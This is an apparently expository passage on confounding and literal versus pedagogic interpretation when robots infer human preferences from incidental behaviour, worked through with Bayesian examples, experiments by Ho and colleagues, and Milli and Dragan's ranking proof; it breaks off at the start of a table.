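# Confounding when robots learn from behaviour people did not intend as instruction

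## How robots infer preferences from behaviour, and where confounding enters

A robot that learns from human behaviour works out what to do from records of people acting, so engineers do not have to write every rule by hand. Some of these records are intended demonstrations, such as a person guiding a robot arm through a movement so that the arm can repeat it. Many more are incidental behaviour, which is what people do for their own purposes without meaning to teach a robot. Incidental behaviour is plentiful and easy to collect, and it reflects what people want, but it also reflects locked gates, bad weather, old routines and other circumstances. A robot that treats all of this as preference will learn the wrong thing, and more data of the same kind may only reinforce the mistake.

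Cars are the largest case, and most of the people whose driving they learn from are just trying to get somewhere. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe a common method in which a fleet of cars records people driving, and engineers train a neural network on a curated part of the record to predict the driver's steering and acceleration from the camera images. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then refines the result. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), production systems need on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours of driving logs.

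The other case is the home, where Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, want a robot to put the cereal bowl out before anyone asks, and to learn when to do so by passively observing the household's routine. They cite user studies in which people would rather have robots learn their habits from observation than give constant instructions. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) starts with less information. An AI model receives a video of one person's day at a desk and has to write a set of rules, each pairing a trigger with a helpful action, before that person has given any feedback.

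### From behaviour to a reward function

The simplest way to use such data is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy the recorded action in each recorded situation. Behaviour cloning ignores the reasons for an action. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, points out one consequence: each logged scene records only what happened next, even where several actions would have been valid. If the driver passed a parked van on the left, the log does not show whether the right side was blocked or would have been just as good.

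Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer why a person acted as they did. It looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, that would make the observed behaviour roughly optimal. This is useful because a reward function can guide a robot in situations the recorded person never met. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea from actions to the traces they leave. If the shoes by the front door are in a neat row, someone made the effort to line them up, and a robot can treat the row as evidence of what the household wants.

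To reason backwards from action to reward, the robot needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's reward function produces the person's actions. The Boltzmann model is one of the most common. In short form, P(action) is proportional to exp(value / temperature). Written out in full:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_r(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_r(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ the situation and $r$ the reward function. $Q_r(s,a)$ is the value of the action, the total reward the person can expect from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The function exp raises $e$, about 2.718, to the given power. The denominator sums over the choice set, every action $a'$ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how erratic the person is. With $\tau = 1$, an action worth 2 points more than its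 rival is about 7.4 times as likely. The person always picks the best option when $\tau$ is close to zero and picks at random when it is very high. Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/\tau$ and call it the rationality parameter.

Jeon and colleagues give a decent argument for this formula. They derive it by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, and assuming as little as possible beyond that. The formula is still a simplification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate say the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use. The gap between the robot's model of a person and the person's actual behaviour is called misspecification.

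Bayes' rule then turns the human model around:

$$P(r \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid s, r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid s, r')\,P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability the robot gives to reward function $r$ before it observes any behaviour. $P(a \mid s, r)$ is the likelihood, which comes from the human model. $P(r \mid a, s)$ is the posterior, the probability of $r$ updated after the robot observes action $a$ in state $s$. The sum runs over all the reward functions $r'$ that the robot considers. A reward function becomes more probable when it makes the observed action more likely than the alternatives do. The robot can never infer a reward function that is missing from the set it considers.

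### A walker beside a lawn

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a simple example in which a robot needs to know whether it may cross a lawn. Walking on the pavement is always allowed, but walking on the grass may be either allowed or forbidden, and the robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/2. It then watches a person walk past on the pavement.

We assume the walker is literal, meaning they act to reach their goal without trying to inform an observer. (A pedagogic walker, who chooses steps to teach, would require a different calculation.) If walking on the grass is allowed, both surfaces serve equally well, so the walker uses each half the time. If it is forbidden, the walker uses only the pavement. Both cases fit the Boltzmann model. Options of equal value have equal probabilities at any temperature, and a ban is a penalty so large relative to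 the temperature that the probability of a step on the grass is practically zero.

So the likelihood of a pavement walk is 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is fine, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

One walk along the pavement raises the probability of "forbidden" from 1/2 to 2/3. The shift is modest because a walker who was free to use the grass would still take the pavement half the time. The likelihoods of independent walks multiply, so after $n$ pavement walks the posterior is $2^n/(2^n+1)$, which is 4/5 after two walks and 32/33, or about 97%, after five. A single walk across the grass would reduce it to zero.

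This arithmetic is correct, but it treats each walk as a fresh choice between two open routes, and the rule about the grass as the only thing that could influence that choice.

### What else could keep the walker off the grass

Many other things could explain the walker's route. There may be a low fence that the robot's camera doesn't pick up, or soaked ground that only the walker has noticed. The walker may have taken the same route every morning for ten years and no longer think about it, or may be pushing a pram, whose wheels sink into turf. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, sort mistakes of this kind by what the observer gets wrong about the person: which actions were possible, what the person knew, and how far ahead the person was planning.

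If a fence blocks the grass, the walker uses the pavement every time, whether or not walking on the grass is forbidden. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the correct posterior probability of a ban after five walks is still 1/2, the robot's prior. (This assumes that fences are no more common around forbidden lawns. If they are, the fence itself is some evidence of a ban, but the walks still add none.) A robot that leaves the fence out of its model reaches 32/33 after five walks and 1024/1025 after ten, because it counts each walk as new evidence when the fence explains the choice of pavement every time.

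Confounding has a fairly strict sense in statistics. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and both of these wet the pavement. Observing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes therefore gives the farmer evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but setting it to ten minutes by hand does not. In notation, $p(s \mid d)$ is the distribution of slipperiness $s$ when someone observes a sprinkler time $d$, and $p(s \mid \mathrm{do}(d))$ is the distribution when someone imposes it. The season is the confounder, a common cause that links sprinkler and rain without either affecting the other.

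Learning from people needs a somewhat wider definition of a confounder, because the preference the robot is trying to infer is itself unobserved. Here, a confounder is an unobserved cause of the behaviour that the learner mistakes for a preference or mixes up with one. The fence qualifies even if it has nothing to do with anyone's rule about the lawn. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that copy an expert. A correlation between what the robot can observe and what the expert does may come from unobserved confounders, with no causal path from one to the other. The robot must also eventually act, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, place seeing and doing on separate levels of knowledge. Observational data can sometimes be used to answer questions about doing, but only with assumptions about the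 causes at work, and the pavement robot's assumptions leave out the fence.

Noise can look like confounding but needs a different remedy. Suppose grass is forbidden and an absent-minded walker strays onto it one time in ten. If the robot's human model includes that slip rate, then seeing eighteen of twenty walks stay on the pavement still raises its probability that grass is forbidden above 99.9%. The slips are independent of one another, so they average out. The effect of a fence that stands there every day doesn't average out, because it influences every walk in the same way.

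Confounding differs from ambiguity, in which several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, even under a perfect human model. For example, a penalty of 50 points for stepping on the grass and a penalty of 500 points would both keep a careful walker on the pavement, so a robot can't distinguish them however many pavement walks it observes. Ambiguity is visible because the posterior remains spread over the candidates. Confounding concentrates the probability on one candidate because the robot has left out another possible cause of the behaviour. If the robot had included "there is a fence" among its hypotheses, its confounding would have become ambiguity. It would know that a ban and a fence explain the walks equally well, and it could check for a fence.

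In real data, confounding can be mistaken for noise. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were poor, even though every decision was right. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot show whether the doctors made mistakes or the dataset is missing something they knew. The choice between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the record or the doctors more.

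### Three questions that are easy to merge

"What does this person want?" can stand for at least three questions, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to the others:

- What will the person do next?
- What was the person trying to achieve?
- What does the person want the robot to do?

Prediction is the easiest to score, since it can soon be checked against the person's next action. The fence hardly matters for prediction alone, because a robot that expects the walker to be on the pavement tomorrow will be right as long as the fence stays up, whatever the cause of the walker's behaviour.

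A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be badly wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the work leads to it can easily score worse, and a training process that rewards only accuracy will then keep the model with the wrong goal.

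Milli and Dragan prove that a human model that predicts behaviour better is not guaranteed to be better at inferring goals, though that is a reasonable expectation. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), for example, argues that its model should lead to better reward learning because it beats the standard Boltzmann model at prediction. Milli and Dragan's counterexample has two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the middle action a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so that action carries no information about the goal. A second model wrongly gives the middle action a probability of 2/3 under the second goal, which makes the nine observations four times less likely. Yet it is better at inferring goals from actions, because the middle action came from the second goal two times out of three. By the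 counts in the dataset, it assigns the nine true goals a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for the better predictor. (The paper prints a cube where its own data call for a square; with the square, the claim holds.) The reversal depends on the robot believing that the two goals are equally common, when one occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct prior, the better predictor would also be better at inferring goals. The example does not show how often such reversals occur.

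Inferring what the person wants the robot to do takes a further step. Patel and Chernova discuss a family of household systems that predict the resident's next action and then have the robot carry it out. They tested one, SLaTe-PRO, in simulated homes. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.634 against a fixed record of the routine, but fell to 0.216 when the simulated resident could respond to what the robot did. Much of that drop came from the robot disturbing the routine it had learned. The test shows that predicting people differs from helping them, but it does not show what real residents would have liked, because the simulated residents had few wishes beyond their recorded routines.

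Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can also treat people's behaviour as evidence of what they want a robot to do without checking that it is. Jeon and colleagues model human behaviour as approximately rational for the "intended reward", meaning what people actually want a robot to optimise. That is a fair starting point for intended demonstrations but a substantial assumption for incidental behaviour, because someone out walking is choosing only their own route. A parent who keeps to the pavement because of the pram may be happy for a delivery robot to cut across the lawn, while someone who walks over the same lawn in soft shoes may be angry to find wheel tracks in it.

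## How people act when they show a task rather than simply do it

The walker beside the lawn was only trying to get somewhere. Suppose instead that the same person knows a robot is watching and wants it to learn that walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is now a poor choice, because each walk along it makes the robot more likely to conclude that the grass is forbidden. A few steps on the grass would show that it is allowed. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of this difference between doing a task and showing it in *Showing versus doing*, then tested whether people behave as the model predicts.

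### A demonstrator who anticipates the observer

The model starts with someone who is just doing the task and whose actions follow the Boltzmann model. The probability of a whole trajectory $j$ (a sequence of states and actions) under reward function $r$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

$$P_{\text{do}}(j \mid r) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, r)$$

An observer who sees the trajectory starts with every reward function equally likely and applies Bayes' rule, as the pavement robot did, to get the posterior $P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid j)$.

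The demonstrator works out what this observer would conclude from each possible trajectory, and favours the ones that lead to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative trajectories. At $\alpha = 0$ the choice is random, at $\alpha = 1$ each trajectory's probability is proportional to the observer's belief in the truth after seeing that trajectory, and at very high values the demonstrator always picks the most informative trajectory.

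In the lawn example, the observer gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3 after seeing a pavement walk and 1 after seeing a walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a demonstrator with $\alpha = 1$ therefore takes it with probability $1/(1 + \tfrac13) = 3/4$, whereas someone merely out walking takes it half the time. With $\alpha = 2$, the demonstrator's probability rises to 9/10. If the grass is forbidden, the demonstrator stays on the pavement like everyone else.

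The last formula has no term for effort or lost reward. Ho and colleagues limit the demonstrator indirectly, by considering only trajectories that somebody doing the task might plausibly take and that are below a maximum length.

### Why one of two equally short paths teaches better

The paper's appendix uses the example of a grid three squares wide and two high. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is either X in the top left corner or Y in the top right. Two paths of two steps lead to X. The inner path goes up then left, and the outer path goes left then up.

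Ho and colleagues prove using only inequalities that a demonstrator will prefer the outer path, but made-up numbers are easier to follow. Suppose a person doing the task steps the wrong way 10% of the time, takes each of two equally good steps 45% of the time, and never moves back down.

| Path taken to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's probability that the goal is X |
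|---|---|---|---|
| Inner: up, then left | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Outer: left, then up | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.98 |

Someone heading for Y might well start by going up and then go left into X by mistake. They would have to make two mistakes to reach X by the outer path. The outer path is therefore better evidence that X is the goal, even though a person who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either path.

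A demonstrator who teaches only weakly ($\alpha = 1$) slightly prefers the outer path, taking it 49% of the time and the inner path 45%. In the other 6% of cases, the demonstrator ends up at the wrong goal. With $\alpha = 10$, the demonstrator takes the outer path 69% of the time and almost never ends up at the wrong goal.

### Two experiments on small grids

For Experiment 1, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed data from 59. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew in each round which one held the reward. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching the reward. The Show group's bonus depended on how well a partner did on the same task. The partner saw the participant's moves but did not know where the reward was.

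For two of the three goals, the model predicts that people who are showing will choose a path that distinguishes their goal from the others. Participants in the Show group took such a path in an average of 1.82 of 3 rounds, compared with 1.05 in the Do group, but they still took the less informative path about 40% of the time. The Show group also zigzagged more often on the way to the third goal (0.83 rounds compared with 0.26). The model had not predicted this, and Ho and colleagues noticed it only when they looked at the data.

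A partner who sees someone reach a goal hardly needs a hint about where it is, so the first experiment left people little to teach. Experiment 2 gave them more to convey. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (a loss of 2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. Ho and colleagues recruited another 60 people and analysed data from 58, half in each group. Everyone knew which colours were safe. People in the Show group also knew that someone else would watch their route and then have to use what it taught them on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to their own bonus.

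The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles where white ones would have done, and stepped back and forth across the boundary between two safe colours:

| Average per participant | Show | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy, which is 0 if someone visits only one colour) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.87 | 0.82 |
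| Revisits to a tile | 1.38 | 0.10 |

The revisits show the sharpest contrast. People doing the task almost never went back to a tile, because nothing in the task rewarded it.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from the Show routes, even though it treated every route as ordinary doing rather than teaching. The Show routes could rule out more reward functions. For example, if a person's shortest route crosses orange tiles and comes nowhere near purple or cyan, it gives no evidence about those two colours, and four of the eight reward functions remain possible. A detour over purple rules out two of those four.

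Although the Show routes give better evidence about the reward, a robot that copied them through behaviour cloning would learn to step back and forth between coloured tiles for no purpose.

In the final version of *Showing versus doing* (2016), the teaching model fitted the Show group better than the ordinary planning model did, even with no limit on how random the planning model could be. This is a reasonable answer to a reviewer's concern, in the NIPS reviews of an earlier draft, that people who are showing just behave more erratically and that their extra wandering would look like teaching. The same reviews contain an objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so the Show group could teach without losing points. Experiment 2 therefore does not measure how far people would go out of their way if detours were penalised.

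### When showing has a price

The later work brings cost into the model. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe a demonstrator who plans one step at a time and values each step by

$$R_{\text{show}} = R + \kappa\,\big[\,b_{t+1}(r^*) - b_t(r^*)\,\big]$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward for the step, and $b_t(r^*)$ is the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function $r^*$ at time $t$. The weight $\kappa$ measures how much the person cares about teaching. If $\kappa = 10$ and a detour would raise the observer's probability of the truth from 1/4 to 1/2, the detour is worth 2.5 points, so the person will make it if it reduces $R$ by two points but not by three. With $\kappa = 0$ the person is simply doing the task, as are most people in a driving log or household record.

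*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a general account of communicative demonstration. It distinguishes instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which also aims to change what an observer believes. A father who ties his daughter's shoes slowly, with exaggerated loops, wants both to get the shoes tied and to teach her how. The paper's first test reuses the routes from the coloured-tile experiment, so it supports the new model but does not independently replicate the 2016 result.

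The second test, in which teaching could lose a participant points, used new participants, 41 in the Show group and 39 in the Do group. Participants lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones once in four. Participants knew which kind they had. In the Show group, a partner had to work out the kind by watching, and the participant won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner was right.

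People in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than those in the Do group, and the odds that a jump was risky, meaning that it might land on red, were about 2.7 times as high. A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because nobody would try to clear a red tile with a jumper they believed to be weak. This inference requires the observer to consider what the person was attempting. When Ho and colleagues simulated a demonstrator on the assumption that observers only count outcomes, the simulation did not produce the extra risky jumps. New observers who watched the recordings had more than twice the odds of answering correctly when the demonstrations came from the Show group.

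So people will accept penalties to teach, at least when a correct answer is worth five times the penalty for a red tile. A model with a teaching motive also fitted the Do group better than one without, though the improvement was far smaller than in the Show group. Either some people show a little without being asked, or the extra parameters fit quirks in behaviour that have nothing to do with teaching. Fitting such a model may therefore be an unreliable way to sort recorded behaviour into teaching and non-teaching.

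### Teaching outside the grid

All participants in these experiments were paid to move a marker around a few coloured squares online. The Show groups had explicit instructions to teach and a financial incentive to do it well, and they believed they were teaching another person. The effect sizes may not carry over to a tired person who is using a real robot in a kitchen and has no bonus at stake.

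*Praxis, demonstration and pantomime* reports motion capture evidence that people slow down and exaggerate their movements when they demonstrate an action rather than simply perform it. Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning*, review work on adults who teach infants. Parents change the size, speed and path of their movements, but not always in the same direction. For example, they shake a rattle faster than usual but turn on a light switch more slowly. Whatever the action, they repeat it more often for an infant than for another adult, perform it closer to the learner and display its effect for longer. A robot therefore can't rely on slowness as a sign of teaching, and repetition seems a better candidate.

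*Guide Me Through the Unexpected* (2025) asked 12 people to teach a robot, and in one condition showed them where outcomes had departed most from the robot's predictions. Without that display, people gave demonstrations where the robot had failed, but with it they concentrated on the places where its predictions were furthest off. In a follow-up simulation, diverse and widespread demonstrations significantly affected how well the robot learned. With only 12 participants, the change in teaching strategy is suggestive at best, but it fits the coloured-tile results, where the more useful routes were also more varied.

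### What incidental behaviour lacks

If people add information when they show a task, a record of them simply doing it lacks that information, and we can say fairly precisely what is missing.

People who are simply doing a task don't take detours to show what is safe. A commuter who is free to cross the lawn doesn't step onto it just to show that it's allowed. A resident may always cook with the old saucepan even though they wouldn't mind a robot using the good one. Records of this behaviour don't show that the other options are permitted, so a robot may infer that they are prohibited.

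Incidental behaviour also lacks repetition for emphasis, though people often repeat actions for other reasons. Someone who passes the lawn 400 times a year is going to work and coming home. A teacher who walked round the edge of the lawn three times in a row, looking at the robot, would be telling it something about the lawn. A robot that gives more weight to repeated actions will mostly learn which errands people run most often.

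Ordinary behaviour also leaves out situations that the person has no reason to enter. The commuter shows what to do when a delivery van blocks the pavement only if a van happens to be there. Someone teaching could pretend that one was there and walk the alternative route. Adding more commuters helps only if some of them meet a van, and even then they may be in a hurry.

Finally, people who teach respond to what the learner gets wrong. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts the ways people would teach a robot, which include demonstration, evaluative feedback (such as rewarding the robot when it turns towards the mess it should clean up) and corrective advice (such as telling it to slow its arm down). A teacher who discovered that the robot had wrongly concluded that the grass was forbidden would correct it. The commuter doesn't know that the robot has concluded anything, so they don't correct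 it and keep walking on the pavement.

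## Literal or pedagogic interpretation: which assumption is safer

When a robot sees someone walk along the pavement, a literal robot assumes that the person is only trying to reach a goal. A pedagogic robot (many papers say "pragmatic") assumes that the person chose the route to inform it, so it draws a stronger conclusion from the same walk. This helps if the person is teaching, but most people in a driving log or a household record are not, and the robot often can't tell whether they are.

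### The case for expecting a lesson

The argument for pedagogic robots starts with a criticism of ordinary IRL, which treats the person as an expert working alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate. They describe learning as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Neither player gets a separate reward for teaching or learning, but both gain if the robot finds out what the person wants.

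In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert working alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the two items are worth 1.00, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the person's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas the lone expert does so only at exactly 0.5.

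Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot had significantly less regret (reward lost by acting on a wrong estimate) when it learned from demonstrations designed to teach than when it learned from expert demonstrations.

This is good evidence that people should teach, but we can learn little from it about how robots should interpret them. In the navigation task, the robot ran ordinary IRL throughout. In the office game, a literal robot and a pedagogic robot would respond the same way to every demonstration, so the whole gain comes from the person.

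Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, change the robot as well. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup. A literal robot seeing the same actions never works out the recipe. With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person, the pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With a very erratic person, the figures were 29% and 24%.

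These percentages compare a pedagogic person and robot with a literal person and robot. They don't show what happens when a pedagogic robot meets a literal person, which is the case that matters for incidental behaviour. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger games but leaves the same gap. Earlier methods had to consider every rule that assigns an action to each possible goal, or $4^4 = 256$ rules at each step with four actions and four recipes. The paper removes that factor from the computation and finds that the simulated person still deliberately takes worse actions because they are better signals.

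Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) use "pragmatic" in a different sense in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. They trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Their pragmatic learner practises on its own movements and earns a reward when it can infer from a movement which goal it was pursuing. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal learner identified an ordinary teacher's goal 31% of the time and a pragmatic learner 61%. With a teacher trained to avoid ambiguity, the figures were 50% and 69%. The practice helped even when the teacher made no effort to be clear. But this learner never assumes that its teacher is trying to be clear, so its success can't support that assumption.

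### One walk on the pavement, read as a lesson

In Milli and Dragan's lawn example, a pedagogic walker always crosses the grass if it is allowed, because crossing is informative. A robot that expects such a walker assigns a pavement walk probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. One pavement walk therefore raises the robot's probability that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 1, while a literal robot's rises only to 2/3.

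The robot's certainty is misplaced whenever a literal walker was free to use either surface and happened to take the pavement. If half of all lawns are open and literal walkers use each surface half the time when they can, this happens on a quarter of first walks. The mistake is also hard to correct. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, the robot's model assigns that event zero probability under every hypothesis it still considers possible, so the update under Bayes' rule is undefined.

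A milder pedagogic model avoids that breakdown. The weakly teaching demonstrator of the previous section crosses permitted grass three times in four, so one pavement walk gives a posterior of 4/5 that the grass is forbidden. Even so, this robot reaches 1024/1025 after five such walks, whereas the literal robot needs ten.

### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mismatches. Let $H_0$ be the literal human, $H_1$ the pedagogic human, $R_0$ the literal robot and $R_1$ the pedagogic robot, and let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that a human and a robot share. By Milli and Dragan's ranking, each payoff in this list is at least as high as the one below it:

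1. $U(H_1,R_1)$: pedagogic human, pedagogic robot
2. $U(H_1,R_0)$: pedagogic human, literal robot
3. $U(H_0,R_0)$: literal human, literal robot
4. $U(H_0,R_1)$: literal human, pedagogic robot

The proof takes one line for each step down the list:

- $R_1$ is by definition the best possible response to $H_1$, so $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
- $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ when paired with the literal robot, so $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
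- $R_0$ is the best possible response to $H_0$, so $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

The lawn can supply numbers. Let the payoff be 1 minus the square of the probability that the robot gives to the wrong answer. A robot does best under this score by reporting its honest probability, so the conditions of the proof hold. After one walk, with both answers equally likely at the start, the average payoffs are:

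| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic walker | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Literal walker | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The 0.75 comes from the quarter of cases in which the pedagogic robot is certain and wrong, and scores nothing.

People can be arbitrarily irrational in the proof, as long as the pedagogic human does no worse than the literal one when paired with a literal robot. The robot, however, must respond perfectly to the human it models, and the proof assumes that real people behave exactly like $H_0$ or $H_1$.

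### What the ranking leaves open

A designer can choose the robot but not whether the walker is literal or pedagogic. The pedagogic robot is better with a pedagogic walker, and the literal robot with a literal one. The ranking only guarantees that the literal robot's lowest payoff, $U(H_0,R_0)$, is at least as high as the pedagogic robot's lowest payoff, $U(H_0,R_1)$.

Mistaking a teacher for a commuter can be worse than mistaking a commuter for a teacher, even though the table shows the reverse. There, the two mistakes lower the payoff by 0.06 and 0.08, and the pedagogic robot does better if more than 60% of walkers are teaching. The result changes if the robot starts with a probability of only 0.3 that grass is forbidden, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. One pavement walk raises the literal robot's probability only to 0.46, so it guesses "allowed" whatever it sees,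 and its payoff is 0.70 with either kind of walker. The pedagogic robot's payoff is 1.00 with a pedagogic walker and 0.65 with a literal one. These payoffs still satisfy the ranking, but the literal robot's mistake now lowers the payoff by 0.30 and the pedagogic robot's by only 0.05. The pedagogic robot therefore does better if more than one walker in seven is teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, build a reply to Milli and Dragan on this weakness, which they call an inference ceiling. If one goal permits a single best action, and a rival goal permits that action and one other, then a single observation can raise a literal robot's belief in the first goal from $b$ to at most

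$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

That is below 1/2 whenever $b$ is below 1/3. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build a shape from blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side, while the rival shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives the rival shape a probability above 2/3, it finishes that shape wherever the person puts the next block. A pedagogic robot would take a block at the side as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pedagogic robots therefore give people more control over the outcome, whether or not the robot's model of the person is accurate.

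That argument is strong when a robot works beside someone who is trying to steer it, especially if the robot must act before it sees a second signal. On the lawn, waiting for a second walk would also solve the problem, since it raises the literal robot from 0.46 to 0.63. The argument is much weaker for recorded behaviour. A commuter isn't trying to steer anything, and a robot that responds strongly to every cue will treat an incidental choice of route as an instruction. If hardly any of the walkers are teaching, the literal robot does better in both versions of the lawn.

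### A test on people who were and were not teaching

Milli and Dragan then compared the two robots on real behaviour. They took the routes from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues and had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions was true. The pairs came out in this order, from most to least accurate:

1. literal robot, people who were showing
2. pedagogic robot, people who were showing
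3. literal robot, people who were doing
4. pedagogic robot, people who were doing

Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, although in theory it should have done better. The difference was not significant, so the safe reading is that the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage even in the conditions designed for it. It did beat the literal robot when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem lies in the difference between real teachers and the model of them.

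One possible explanation is that some of the supposed teachers weren't teaching much. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those demonstrating it. Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people follow the pedagogic model and the rest are literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

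They also modelled each person as a mixture, with every action coming from the pedagogic model with probability $\alpha$ and from the literal model otherwise. If everyone has an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the value that best fits the group, the pedagogic robot is 97% accurate. If each simulated person instead has the $\alpha$ that best fits one real participant, accuracy drops to 90%. These individual estimates cluster towards both ends of the scale, so a robot tuned to the average teacher would match few actual teachers.

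This accounts for only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the model, which leaves it unexplained. Their evidence also comes from one small grid and one set of model parameters, which Ho and colleagues chose because the simulated routes resembled the human ones. With other grids or parameters, the difference between the two robots might be smaller.

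### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses about the reward. They used a mixed model, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which predicted the showing group's actions far better than either pure model. Even a 1% admixture improved its predictions a great deal.

The counterexample from the first section shows in miniature how prediction and inference can come apart. The table sets out its nine observations and the probability that each model gives to every action under each goal, with the better predictor as model A:

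| Action | Times seen with goal 1 | Times seen with goal 2 | Model A (goal 1, goal 2) | Model B (goal 1, goal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
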